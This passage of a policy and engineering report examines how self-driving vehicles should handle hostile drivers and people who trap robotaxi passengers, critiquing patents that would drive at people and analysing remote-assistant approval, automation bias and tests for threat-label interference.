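Yoshizawa and Preneel (2022), in *Misbehaviour Reporting in ETSI ITS Standard Considered Broken*, criticised an earlier version of the ETSI standard, so a developer should check whether their objections still apply to the 2026 text. ETSI also notes that Europe's 2018 certificate policy postponed its requirements for misbehaviour reporting to a later release. Some roads may therefore have no working authority investigating reports, even though the technical standard is detailed.

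The North American approach is similar. SAE International's *V2X Misbehavior Reporting* (2024) defines a report format for connected vehicles there, and the ETSI standard includes a module for reports on the American type of safety message. ETSI relies on the 2022 edition of IEEE 1609.2, a security standard for vehicle communications, for signatures and certificates. *Credential management supporting V2X commercial deployments* (2025), from the car and telecoms association 5GAA, lists a Misbehavior Authority among the roles in a credential management system.

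An operator that reports drivers to the police could adopt much of this. Each report would include the original recording, with the seconds before the incident, and would describe what the car did but not give a threat score. The operator would send one report per incident, check any of its vehicles that produced an unusual number of reports, and delete footage of drivers it decided not to report. It would also need to know when the police found a report to be wrong, so that it could measure how often its reports accused harmless people.

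## Deciding what to do when people block or attack the vehicle

A vehicle can avoid a threat only if it has room to move away. If one car stops in front of it and another pulls up behind, slowing down or choosing a new route won't help. Two people on foot can also trap it by standing at either end, because the software won't drive into them. The vehicle then has to wait, however frightened its passengers are, or move towards somebody. The action limits described so far all favour waiting, so the passengers need some other protection.

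### What happened to trapped passengers

At about 3:30 a.m. on 9 May 2026, Sherman Watson was sitting in the front passenger seat of a Waymo at a traffic light in San Francisco. According to World Journal's *Waymo乘客凌晨遭襲受困 自駕計程車安全再受考驗*, which relays the *San Francisco Chronicle*'s report, a man grabbed the front bumper and the car stayed where it was. He and a second man then took turns hitting the windscreen with stick-like objects. A remote assistant noticed that the car wasn't moving and called the police. Watson asked the support staff to move it, but they refused because it was blocked. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) adds that the ordeal lasted about ten minutes and that Watson had no way to sound the horn.

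Doug Fulop had a similar experience in the same city in January. In *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026), a *New York Times* article reprinted in The Star, he describes a man who punched the windows, tried to lift the car and threatened to kill him and two other passengers. Waymo's support line told them that it would not direct the car away while someone stood nearby, and that they would be fine with the doors locked. Eventually bystanders began cheering the man on, which distracted him. He stepped away, and the car drove off.

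The table adds two cases, one of them from KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster.

| Incident | How people blocked the car | Duration | What support staff did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco, September 2024 | Two men stood in front and demanded the passenger's phone number | A few minutes | Contacted her and offered to call the police |
| Los Angeles, May 2025 | Five men on e-bikes surrounded the car and banged on the windows | About 5 minutes | Not reported |
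| San Francisco, January 2026 | One man attacked the car and threatened to kill the passengers | About 6 minutes | Stayed on the phone but wouldn't move the car |
| San Francisco, May 2026 | Two men smashed the windscreen | About 10 minutes | Called the police but wouldn't move the car |

In the 2024 case, the car remained stopped after the men left, until the passenger pressed the support button. That delay did not protect pedestrians, so Waymo could presumably shorten it without putting anyone at risk.

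Passengers can also be in danger while the car is moving. *Users of robot taxis in San Francisco targeted* (Anchorage Daily News, 2024, carrying *Washington Post* reporting) describes a woman named Stephanie whose Waymo was taking her home when a carload of young men began following it and shouting at her. She didn't know how to change the car's route. A 911 dispatcher told her they couldn't send a police car to a moving vehicle. The men gave up about a minute from her house.

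The Los Angeles passenger, Anders Sorman-Nilsson, said he had felt safe without a human driver, because a driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet.

None of these accounts mentions an injured passenger, though Fulop was sure the man would have broken a window if he had kept hitting the same one. Waymo calls such incidents rare, and per trip they probably are, but it made 15 million trips in 2025. Even a hypothetical rate of one incident per 100,000 trips would mean 150 incidents a year.

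### General Motors' design: warn, report, then leave

General Motors received a patent in August 2025 on a system that responds to hostile people in stages. *Responses to vulnerable road user's adversarial behavior* (Khamis, Tong and Burns, 2025) describes three programs that look for different signs of hostility. One checks whether a pedestrian is taking too long to cross when the vehicle has right of way. The others compare the person's body language and nearby sounds with known examples of threatening behaviour. The system rates the situation "no risk" if none of the programs finds a sign of hostility, "low" if one or two do, and "high" if all three do.

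| Rating | First response | If the behaviour continues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No risk | None | None |
| Low | A visual or audible warning | Back away or take another route |
| High | A report to a support service, the authorities or others | Back away, take another route, or hand control to a passenger or remote driver |

None of these responses involves driving at anyone, though backing away is avoidance only as long as the space behind is clear.

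The ratings are less reassuring because they could flag harmless people. Someone with a walking frame who crosses slowly could get a "low" rating from the first program alone, and the vehicle might honk at them. In one version, the rating also rises with time, so the same person could reach "high" just by still being in the road. Sounds that count as hostile include shouting, cursing and a "derisive deep male voice", so the system could treat many people leaving a bar as hostile. It also treats a gesture as more suspicious when several people make it, though a group of tourists might all wave at a driverless car. The exception is at crossings controlled by a police officer or traffic warden, where the system assumes that nobody is being hostile.

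Most of these mistakes would cause a needless honk or a short detour, but a mistaken report could do more harm, for the reasons given in the previous section.

Handing control to a passenger is the riskiest part of the design. The vehicle uses its sensors to decide whether a passenger is eligible to drive, but people often take taxis because they have been drinking, and being attacked can impair anyone's judgement. If the vehicle is completely surrounded, the new driver faces the same choice the software did, and may well choose to drive through the crowd. A developer that wants a handover should leave collision avoidance on even when a passenger is driving.

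The patent also covers only pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users, so a driver who boxes the vehicle in with a car would get no rating until he got out.

### The escape mode that drives at people

*Vehicle with autonomous feature override for theft prevention* (2018), a US patent application, proposes a drastic answer to the same problem. In its main example, one robber stands in front of the car and another behind it while a third robs the people inside. The passenger can press an emergency button, or use a voice command or gesture. Some versions require several presses to prevent accidents. In a fully self-driving vehicle, the system then takes these steps, some of which may overlap:

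1. It identifies the farthest and the smallest person inside the "safety zone", the area around the vehicle where a person's presence normally triggers the brakes.
2. It computes an escape route.
3. It switches off collision avoidance.
4. It alerts the police.
5. It drives along the route.
6. It records video and other sensor data.

The application gives several ways to choose the route. The vehicle can head towards the side with fewer people, or towards the person who is farthest away and so has the most time to move. It can also head towards the smallest person, because hitting them would do less damage to the car and make escape more likely.

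The software estimates a person's size by multiplying their height by their width. In the application's example, a person 74 inches tall and 41 inches wide scores 3,034, and one 76 inches tall and 36 inches wide scores 2,736, so the vehicle heads for the second. A child 45 inches tall and 14 inches wide would score 630, so the vehicle would head for the child rather than either adult.

In the application, the best path is the one that causes the least bodily harm "and/or" gives the best chance of escape. Those aims conflict in the child's case, and the size rule favours escape. The sample code also contains an error. Under the claims, the vehicle moves towards the smaller group, but the code makes it reverse when more people are behind it than in front, so a car running that code would drive into the larger group.

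The escape mode becomes interference at step 5 if the vehicle sets off along a route with a person in it. The vehicle then gets away either because the person jumps aside or because it knocks them down. If the route is empty, the step is still avoidance, and the vehicle can take it with collision avoidance switched on.

But step 5 only carries out what the software chose at step 2 and made possible at step 3, so a designer should change those earlier steps. The software should discard any route with a person in it, and collision avoidance should stay on throughout. The passenger would still have a useful button that makes the vehicle look for open space, call the police and start recording.

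Both documents are proposals, and neither shows that any vehicle on the road uses its method.

### Self-defence and necessity

After Fulop's story appeared, SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) asked whether the car should have tried to escape even if it might have struck the attacker or a pedestrian. A human driver in that position would have some legal protection. The law varies between countries and American states, but self-defence generally requires a reasonable belief that force is necessary against an imminent, unlawful attack, and the force must be proportionate. Driving at someone can kill them, so doing so in self-defence usually requires a threat of death or serious injury, though some places also allow deadly force against certain violent crimes, such as robbery.

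A driver could therefore have a good defence for hitting a man who was smashing the window and shouting that he would kill everyone inside, but would have a very poor one for hitting the men who stood in front of a car and asked for a phone number.

Self-defence justifies force against an attacker. A driver who harms a bystander while escaping has to argue necessity instead, which means that the harm avoided was greater than the harm done. This defence is much weaker when somebody dies, and English courts have generally refused it to people who kill an innocent person to save themselves since an 1884 case in which two shipwrecked sailors killed and ate a cabin boy. A driver breaking out of the crowd around Fulop's car might have hit someone who had only cheered. The escape mode makes this more likely when it picks the farthest person, because that person is the least likely to be attacking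 the car.

Serious arguments support letting a manufacturer program the same act in advance. Passengers have as much right to defend themselves as drivers do, and the law generally lets one person defend another. By removing the driver, the company has taken away passengers' usual means of escape, so it seems to owe them some protection. A rule that engineers wrote calmly could also be narrower than a frightened driver's reaction. And if everyone knows the car will never move towards a person, any two people can block it and trap its passengers for as long as they like.

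The best reply is that the law tolerates a driver's use of force because the driver can judge the particular situation, which isn't possible when writing a rule years earlier. In *People v. Ceballos* (1974), the California Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had rigged a pistol to fire at anyone who opened his garage door, after it shot a teenage boy. The court reasoned that someone who is present may realise that deadly force isn't needed, whereas a device would shoot a child or a firefighter as readily as a burglar.

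A supporter of the escape mode could answer that, unlike in the garage, the passenger is present and has to press the button. That difference is real, but the passenger decides only that the car should leave and relies on the software to identify anyone in its way. A passenger looking at a man with a hammer at the side window may not know that a child is standing behind the car.

A 2021 Oklahoma law protects drivers from liability if they unintentionally injure someone while fleeing a riot, reasonably believed they were in serious danger, and took due care. A company that had programmed its cars to head for the smallest person would struggle to argue that the resulting injury was unintentional.

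Passengers may also press the button when they are not in danger. Suppose that in 15 million trips a year, 15 passengers face an attack that they can survive only if the car drives through people, and one passenger in 100,000 presses the button without good reason, perhaps as a joke or because a harmless crowd frightened them. That makes 150 wrong presses and 15 justified ones, so ten out of every eleven presses would endanger people needlessly. These figures are invented, but safeguards against misuse would have to be extraordinarily effective to reverse the ratio. Asking remote staff to confirm each press would help only if they answered in time, which the next section examines.

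The sensors may also be impaired during an attack, when the mode depends on them. *SF couple describes feeling 'trapped' riding in Waymo driverless car* (Pena, 2024) reports that a person tried to cover a Waymo's sensors while two passengers were inside. If the software can't detect who is in front of the vehicle, it can't limit its force to the attacker.

A ban on driving at people is the better rule for now, because the software can't reliably tell an attacker from a bystander or a deadly threat from a frightening one. The ban also matches current practice. Koopman, whose study of the Cruise crash came up earlier, told the *Post* that robotaxi passengers can't order the car to break the rules of the road, for instance by driving into someone in self-defence. The strongest objection is that this is little comfort to the passenger. Developers should admit that the ban will probably lead,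 sooner or later, to a passenger suffering an injury that a taxi driver could have prevented.

### Protecting passengers without driving at anyone

Locked doors gave most of these passengers the time they needed, and stronger glass would give passengers more. Windscreens are laminated with a plastic layer that holds the pieces together when they crack, but repeated blows can still break through. The San Francisco District Attorney alleges that in August 2025 a man stomped on the windscreen of an occupied Waymo about five times, then jumped on it with both feet and caved it in. Many side windows break much more easily, so laminating those too would be a sensible start. Passengers must always be able to open the doors from inside, since people have set robotaxis on fire.

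A vehicle can also leave slowly through any open space. At 0.5 m/s, with a response time of 0.3 s and braking of 3 m/s², it needs very little room to stop:

stopping distance = (0.5 m/s × 0.3 s) + (0.5 m/s)² ÷ (2 × 3 m/s²) ≈ 0.19 m

The vehicle could therefore creep past someone standing at its side and still stop if they stepped into its path. At 3 m/s it would need 2.4 m to stop. An attacker can easily walk faster than a car moving at 0.5 m/s, so this works best when he is distracted, as the man attacking Fulop's car was, or when a wider space opens and the car can speed up. The vehicle shouldn't move while someone is holding on to it or might be underneath.

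Creeping towards people until they step aside is interference regardless of speed, because it works only if they move. It is also unlikely to work on a determined attacker, who will soon learn that the car always stops.

The vehicle can leave more easily before the last gap closes. At a red light, it can stop a few metres further back than usual to leave room to steer around a car that stops in front of it. This has almost no drawback, so even very weak evidence of a threat is enough to justify it.

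Sometimes only objects are in the way. In Denver in autumn 2026, a man stopped his Toyota in front of Waymos, placed orange cones around them and threw eggs at them. Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times* reports that police and company officials linked him to at least 30 egg attacks. Pushing over a cone harms nobody, unless it marks a hole or protects a road worker. A remote assistant could use the cameras to rule out both and let the car roll over the cone, though the Toyota might still be in the way. The escape-mode application describes a similar risk with large cardboard boxes. The assistant would have to be sure that nobody was inside or behind the box.

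When the vehicle can't leave, live contact matters more. The staff member should tell the passenger what the car can see, whether the police are coming and what will happen next. Watson's support team couldn't tell him when officers would arrive. Either of them should also be able to sound the horn, which might attract help and harms nobody. (A cap on its use would still make sense, given what happened in the San Francisco parking lot.)

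The operator is also well placed to make the emergency call, because it knows the car's exact location and can describe the attackers. For a passenger like Stephanie, staff could change the destination to a police station or another busy, well-lit place, then tell the dispatcher where the car will stop. By late 2024, Waymo's passengers and support staff could change a destination, though staff couldn't choose the route. Police can end the problem once they arrive. Wang (2025), in *Waymos stalled, confused as people climb, flip off from robotaxis in California*, reports that officers in San Francisco cleared a large crowd so that a blocked Waymo could drive on.

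Recordings could discourage attacks if the police received them. Waymo declined to give Stephanie footage that might have shown her pursuers' licence plate, and it also refused Watson's request. The company says it responds to lawful requests from investigators, but according to Barmann, the San Francisco police couldn't seek a warrant for Watson's footage unless Waymo wanted to press charges. In Denver, Waymo did report seven of the incidents. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, reports that prosecutors declined to charge the man because the eggs had not damaged the cars, although they were still collecting evidence and looking for a legal way to stop him. At least one of those cars had a passenger inside, but the reason prosecutors gave considered only damage to the cars.

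## Deciding which responses need a human's approval

When people attacked robotaxis with passengers inside, support staff could often tell that something was wrong but could do little to help. One remedy would be to give staff more authority and have a person review every serious response to a suspected threat before the vehicle acts. This review only works if the person can answer in time and knows enough to reject a response.

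### Which responses can wait for an answer

When the self-driving vehicle first sees the weaving car, the car is 40 m ahead and contact is 8 seconds away. Suppose a remote assistant takes 5 seconds to reply. In that time, the vehicle travels 125 m and closes the gap by 25 m. It could still avoid contact by braking at about 0.8 m/s², but only if the weaving car holds its speed. If that car slowed to 15 m/s just after the vehicle sent its question, the two would collide after 4 seconds, before the answer arrived.

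Five seconds is also only an average. If answer times followed an exponential distribution, a common assumption for waiting times, one answer in five would take more than 8 seconds. The vehicle therefore has to handle anything urgent by itself.

| Response | How long it can wait | Who should decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency braking or swerving | Less than a second | The vehicle |
| Leaving more room | A few seconds | The vehicle, because a mistake costs little |
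| An unusual route, such as around a crash scene | Minutes, if the vehicle has stopped somewhere safe | A person can approve it |
| Moving off after hitting someone | Until somebody has checked around and under the vehicle | A person |
| Reporting a driver to the police | Usually minutes | A person |

The response to a collision in Santa Monica followed this division. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a Waymo travelling at 17 mph (7.6 m/s) braked but still hit a student, who reported minor injuries. The vehicle stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote agent in Michigan then called 911 and later directed the vehicle to the kerb. Nobody could have approved the braking in time, but the move to the kerb could wait for a person's decision.

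### What remote staff can do

California's rules, updated in April 2026, distinguish remote drivers from remote assistants. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a remote driver performs some or all of the driving in real time. A remote assistant gives information or advice so that the vehicle can continue its trip, or alerts it that it needs to fall back to a safe stop. The assistant can also give the vehicle new goals.

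Operators rarely publish details of this work, but in February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven of them about it. For Aurora, Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote that staff can only inform or advise the truck, which acts on a suggestion only when it finds a safe way to do so. The other companies' letters make similar claims, with some differences in what staff may do:

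| Operator | What staff may do | Can they move the vehicle directly? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aurora | Give information or advice | No |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve choices outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour | No |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path | No |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | No |
| Zoox | Assess a scene or suggest a path | No |
| Waymo | Answer questions or suggest a path | Only to prompt a stopped vehicle onto the shoulder at 2 mph |
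| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, or nudge the car forwards or backwards | Yes, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort |

When Waymo replied, it had never used its 2 mph tool outside training. Tesla's staff can take direct control only when the car is almost stationary. Even at 10 mph (4.5 m/s), a car would travel about 6 m before it began to brake, given a transmission delay of 0.3 seconds and a human reaction time of one second.

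Companies also differ in what their staff can see and hear. Zoox's staff see what the vehicle detects and what it plans to do, and they hear the sound it picks up. Motional's staff have the exterior cameras and sensors but no pictures or sound from the cabin, so during an attack they would need a colleague or the passenger to tell them what was happening inside.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, pays particular attention to transmission delay. It compares the operators' figures and criticises Waymo for using staff in the Philippines, whose median one-way delay is 250 milliseconds, against 150 for its American staff. A vehicle travelling at 25 m/s covers 2.5 m in that extra tenth of a second. This matters for remote driving, but less for remote assistance, where Waymo says a complete answer takes "a matter of seconds", most of which must be the time a person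 needs to look and decide.

More importantly, no company disclosed how often its vehicles request help. Senator Edward J. Markey's office announced that he would introduce a bill to require reporting and set standards for staff qualifications, location and delay.

### When every vehicle asks at once

Waymo says in its letter that it has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. This can work because assistants respond to a request from one vehicle and then return to a shared pool, rather than watching particular vehicles. Waymo also says its vehicles resolve most requests before an assistant replies.

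The arrangement failed in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company says in The Verge's *Waymo explains Saturday’s self-driving shutdown in San Francisco* that its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the vehicles sometimes asked a person to confirm that it was safe. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Driverless Robotaxis Still Need A Lot Of Human Assistance* reports that a "concentrated spike" of requests created a backlog, and the waiting vehicles blocked traffic. The California State Assembly paper counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get vehicles moved, and were on hold for 53 minutes during one call.

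A queue can form quickly. If 1,000 vehicles ask at the same moment and 70 free assistants each need 10 seconds per answer, the last vehicle waits roughly two and a half minutes. By then, the first vehicles may have reached another dark signal and asked again.

Threat labels could cause the same problem. A rowdy crowd leaving a football match might trigger hundreds of requests within minutes, all from the same few streets. If an operator required approval for each response, its vehicles would be left waiting in the crowd. Operators should therefore ask people only when their answer could change what the vehicle does, and plan for times when nobody is free. Zoox sensibly reduces the number of robotaxis available when its remote staff are too busy.

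Where the vehicle waits also matters. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith distinguishes a vehicle that keeps moving safely or reaches a low-risk stop while it waits from one that simply pauses. Pausing in the middle of an intersection creates a new hazard, even though it may look cautious.

Since 1 July 2026, California has required operators to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. This rule should prevent another 53-minute wait, but it doesn't limit how long a vehicle waits for a response to its own requests.

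### The wrong answer in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus picking up children on the other side of the road. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the vehicle sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The vehicle then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

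These findings are preliminary and don't explain why the agent got it wrong. Senator Markey's office asked whether the agent held an American driving licence and whether the picture was out of date. The agent worked in Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff wasn't the cause. A delay of a few hundred milliseconds probably wasn't the cause either, because the bus was standing still. The traffic may have misled the agent, though this is a guess. Four human drivers had already passed the bus when the answer came and a fifth followed the Waymo past it, all of them also illegally.

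The case also weakens the operators' assurance that their vehicles ignore unsafe advice. Waymo's letter describes a vehicle that delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. That safeguard works because a vehicle's sensors can usually detect whether a path is clear, regardless of the assistant's advice. A vehicle is much less able to check a fact that it needed a person to supply. In Austin, the vehicle asked for help because it was unsure about the signals, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer.

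The same applies to a threat label. If the vehicle sends the query "Is this driver trying to hit us?" and a tired assistant wrongly answers yes, the vehicle can't use its sensors to catch the error, because they can't detect motive.

Austin's schools have reported many more violations, at least 19 by School Bus Fleet's count. Another, on 25 March 2026, came after Waymo's recall and led to a further federal investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. The NTSB has so far described a mistaken answer only in the January case, so it would be wrong to attribute all of these violations to remote staff. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

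A remote assistant's wrong answer about a traffic light could cause harm within a second or two. In January 2024, according to NHTSA (2024), a Waymo waiting at a San Francisco intersection started forward against a red light. A moped rider lost control, fell and slid in front of it, but neither the rider nor the moped touched the vehicle. A remote assistant who misread a light could cause the same kind of fall, and a checker that looked only for a clear path might not detect the danger until the moped appeared.

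### Why approval can become a formality

People who review a machine's work tend to rely on the machine, even when they have the information to catch its mistakes. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999) with students who watched gauges in a simulated flight task. Some had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, those students responded correctly 59% of the time, against 97% for students who had no aid. Some students with the aid also followed its wrong advice, although reliable gauges contradicted it.

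Rare mistakes are especially easy to miss. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for target objects in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1 in 100 did. An assistant who approves hundreds of reasonable requests in a row may be just as likely to miss the bad one.

Neither experiment involved remote assistants, who have more training than student volunteers and deal with real vehicles, so the percentages can't be applied directly to a robotaxi operator. But there is little reason to think that trained staff are immune.

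Their working conditions could make the problem worse. Waymo assesses its assistants on correctness and handling time, and Motional also tracks how long a request takes to resolve. Measuring speed makes sense when vehicles are waiting in traffic, but it discourages assistants from replaying a clip to look for a pothole. Waymo withdraws an assistant's certification immediately after a mistake, which encourages care as long as somebody notices the mistake. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts with breaks. May Mobility's shifts are under eight hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, a schedule that seems better suited to a job that depends on attention.

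The assistant also depends on what the vehicle sends. If a lorry hides the pothole from the cameras, the assistant sees only a car swerving. A display that draws a red box around the car and labels it "aggressive" makes the swerve look even worse.

The detector described earlier shows how much this matters. Out of 100,000 drivers, it flags 95 dangerous ones and 999 harmless ones. Suppose that each human reviewer confirms 95% of the dangerous drivers, and that reviewers differ only in how many false alarms they reject:

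| Review | Harmless drivers still flagged | Probability that a flagged driver is dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 999 | 8.7% |
| One person who rejects 20% of false alarms | 799 | 10% |
| One person who rejects 90% | 100 | 47% |
| Two people who each reject 90%, independently | 10 | 90% |

Agreement from a reviewer who mostly trusts the label barely raises the probability. Even a careful reviewer's agreement doesn't raise it to the 67% threshold for blocking in the earlier example. Agreement from two careful reviewers would raise it above that threshold only if their mistakes were unrelated, which is unlikely when both watch the same clip.

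### Confirming, approving and overriding

A person can check a vehicle's response in three ways, each with a different effect on what the vehicle may do.

Confirming a label means answering a question about the world, such as whether a driver is dangerous or a bus has its signals on. The answer can affect what the vehicle does, even though the person doesn't tell it to do anything. The agent in Austin gave a one-word factual answer, and the vehicle drove off because of it. A developer should therefore work out what each possible answer would allow the vehicle to do. A confirmed threat label should let it leave more room or prepare a report, but not do anything more forceful.

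A person who approves an action accepts a particular plan, such as driving around a crash scene on the wrong side of the road. They can see the proposed path and judge its consequences, and the independent checker can still reject it. This kind of approval suits unusual but harmless manoeuvres. May Mobility's staff do something similar when they approve choices outside the vehicle's usual behaviour, which the software must then validate.

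Overriding a limit means making the vehicle do something the checker would otherwise forbid. If a remote assistant could do this, the action limits would be only as reliable as that person's judgement during a busy shift.

None of these roles should let an operator's staff authorize the vehicle to interfere with a suspected threat. A person has time to review a response only when the danger develops slowly, and then the vehicle can usually wait or move away. When it can do neither, the assistant has to judge from a few camera views whether someone is an attacker and whether anyone else is in the way.

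An override could also be misused. Someone with a stolen account or a malicious employee could send a vehicle at people, and a flaw in the override system could expose the whole fleet. Operators protect these accounts with encryption and extra login checks, but Aurora goes further by giving nobody remote control of its trucks' steering, brakes or accelerator. If a vehicle won't accept remote driving commands, nobody can use a stolen account to ram someone with it.

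Supporters of letting a remote assistant approve the use of force could reasonably ask why a taxi driver may use force to save a passenger when a calm, trained assistant may not. The California Supreme Court objected to the rigged pistol because no person was there to judge whether force was necessary. A remote assistant could make that judgement while speaking to the passenger and watching the attacker. The attack on Sherman Watson's Waymo lasted about ten minutes, long enough for two people to review it.

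The comparison is strongest when the attack is long and clearly deadly, because a ban on overrides could then lead to a death. But the taxi driver can turn round to see whether a child is behind the car and can stop the moment someone falls, while the assistant sees only what the cameras show and reacts after a delay. An operator would also have to maintain the override constantly on every vehicle for very few attacks. With the technology that operators describe, the risk of misuse and error seems greater than the benefit.

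An operator could keep the checker on and still make an exception for a police officer's instruction, provided that staff verify who is asking. For example, an officer might ask a stationary robotaxi to stay across a lane to protect people at a crash scene. That would restrict other drivers, so it is interference, but the officer has the authority to close the lane and can see the traffic. California requires remote assistants to be able to follow first responders' instructions. The exception would depend on the officer's order, not on how the vehicle rates any driver, and it shouldn't extend to stopping a fleeing car.

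Any assistant should be able to make the vehicle more cautious, for example by cancelling a police report or ordering a controlled stop. California requires assistants to be able to stop a vehicle, but the vehicle must still choose a suitable place.

### What a sound check contains

The assistant should see the evidence before the vehicle's conclusion. For a suspected dangerous driver, the evidence is the measured speeds and the recording that a fair police report would include. The assistant could then describe what the driver did before the display shows the vehicle's conclusion. This takes longer, so it suits police reports better than cases where the vehicle is waiting in a live lane.

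The question should also cover only one fact. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions, so a "No" could mean that the vehicle isn't a school bus or that its signals are off. Separate questions about the bus, its lights and its stop arms would show what the assistant had misjudged. An "I can't tell" button would give the assistant an alternative to guessing, as long as the operator didn't penalise people for using it.

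If no one answers, the vehicle needs a default that is safe in its situation. Aurora's trucks would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. For a police report, the default is to send nothing. A vehicle stopped at a school bus should remain stopped.

Collisions need their own default for when nobody answers. According to Waymo's letter, staff receive an alert to confirm a collision, but the vehicle is designed to pull over with or without their confirmation. Pulling over could be appropriate after a light bump. If the vehicle has hit a pedestrian, though, pulling over could repeat Cruise's mistake, so in that case the vehicle should stay still if nobody answers.

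Asking a second person is worth the delay when a mistake could kill someone. Suppose the vehicle in Austin estimated a 50% chance that the bus's signals were active, and assistants answer correctly 99% of the time. After one assistant answers "No", the chance that the signals are active is 1%. If passing an active bus does 1,000 units of harm on average and waiting needlessly does 1, the earlier formula gives a threshold of about 0.1%, so the vehicle should still wait. A second, independent "No" would reduce the chance to about 0.01%, and the vehicle could go.

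This works only if the second assistant is independent. Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000) that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to follow wrong advice from an automated aid. The second assistant should therefore answer without seeing the vehicle's label or the first assistant's answer, ideally using a different camera angle. If the two disagree, the vehicle takes the more cautious option.

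Finally, the operator needs a log that lets an investigator reconstruct the decision. It should contain the question, the pictures the assistant saw, the answer, how long the assistant took to answer and what the vehicle did next. Aurora records each session under the assistant's user ID. May Mobility adds every staff proposal to the vehicle's log and records assistants' screens, but after the session ends it doesn't keep the raw data streamed to them. For a serious decision, the operator should keep that data too, because a screen recording can't show what the display left out.

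An operator can also use the log to check whether approval has become a formality. It could occasionally show assistants a recorded request that they should refuse, with no real vehicle connected, much as airports insert images of fake weapons to test baggage screeners. If assistants approve 30 out of 100 such requests, their approval isn't reliable enough to justify any response that would be dangerous if the vehicle were wrong.

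## Testing whether threat labels lead to interference

An assessor can test whether threat labels lead a self-driving vehicle to interfere with other drivers by attaching a label to a car that has done nothing to deserve it. A well-designed vehicle gives that car more room. If it also brakes in front of the car or keeps it from leaving its lane, the label has led to interference. The rules and standards for self-driving vehicles don't prescribe this test, so the steps and limits below are suggestions.

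### The same scene with and without a label

The basic test runs one simulated traffic scene twice and changes only the label:

1. Save everything that defines the scene, including each car's position and speed, how each simulated driver behaves, and the random seed (the number from which the simulator generates chance events).
2. Run the scene several times without a label, to find out how much the results vary by themselves.
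3. Run it again with a threat label on one car. Insert the label between the software that classifies drivers and the planner, so that the car's driving stays the same.
4. Compare the imposed braking, smallest gaps, blocked exits and warnings for every road user in the scene.

An exit is a way for a driver to get past or away from the vehicle, such as an open lane or a slip road. It counts as blocked if the driver could have used it had the vehicle not been there. Warnings include police reports as well as the horn.

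Some planners have no separate threat label to insert. For those, the assessor can run the test twice, with the other car weaving for 30 seconds in one run and driving steadily in the other, and then keep its position and speed the same in both runs from that point on.

Suppose the vehicle is following the weaving car at 20 m/s, and a third driver is approaching in the next lane at 30 m/s. With the label, the vehicle changes lane immediately, 20 m in front of that driver. If the driver takes a second to react, 10 m remain in which to lose 10 m/s:

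imposed braking = (10 m/s)² ÷ (2 × 10 m) = 5 m/s²

| Measure (invented results) | Without the label | With the label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Braking imposed on the weaving driver | 0 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| Braking imposed on the third driver | 0 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
| Smallest gap to the weaving car | 30 m | 36 m |
| Time with a blocked exit | 0 s | 0 s |
| Warnings | 0 | 0 |

This design fails because of its effect on the third driver. An assessor who measured only the effect on the weaving car would pass it, because the label increased the gap.

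The assessor should fix the failure criteria before running anything. A reasonable set would fail the design if any of these happens:

- The vehicle imposes more than 2 m/s² of braking on anyone in an optional manoeuvre, with or without the label.
- The label makes the vehicle block an exit that it otherwise leaves open.
- The label makes the vehicle move closer to the labelled car when it had room to stay away.
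- The label triggers a response that isn't on the permitted list, or a warning whose threshold the evidence doesn't meet.

The first criterion covers both runs because a vehicle that pushes everybody would show no difference between them.

Averages can hide a failure. If the label reduces imposed braking by 0.1 m/s² in 999 scenes and raises it by 6 m/s² in one, average imposed braking still falls by about 0.09 m/s². The assessor must therefore check the worst pairs individually.

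The assessor should also count how often the independent checker rejects the planner's paths. If the threat label raises that count from 2 to 40 per thousand scenes, the vehicle may still behave well, but only the checker is preventing interference.

### False, repeated and shared labels

The next tests feed the vehicle labels that are wrong in the ways that real ones are likely to be.

| Test | What the assessor does | Result that fails the design |
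| --- | --- | --- |
| False label | Labels a harmless car, a cyclist or a patrol car as a threat with 100% probability | Any response beyond avoidance |
| Repeated label | Sends one flag 20 times | The estimated probability rises as if there were 20 separate events |
| Shared label | Sends one vehicle's flag to five others | The vehicles confirm each other's flag or jointly block the car |
| Provoking driver | Has a driver cut in and brake repeatedly | The vehicle closes the gap or brakes to punish the driver |

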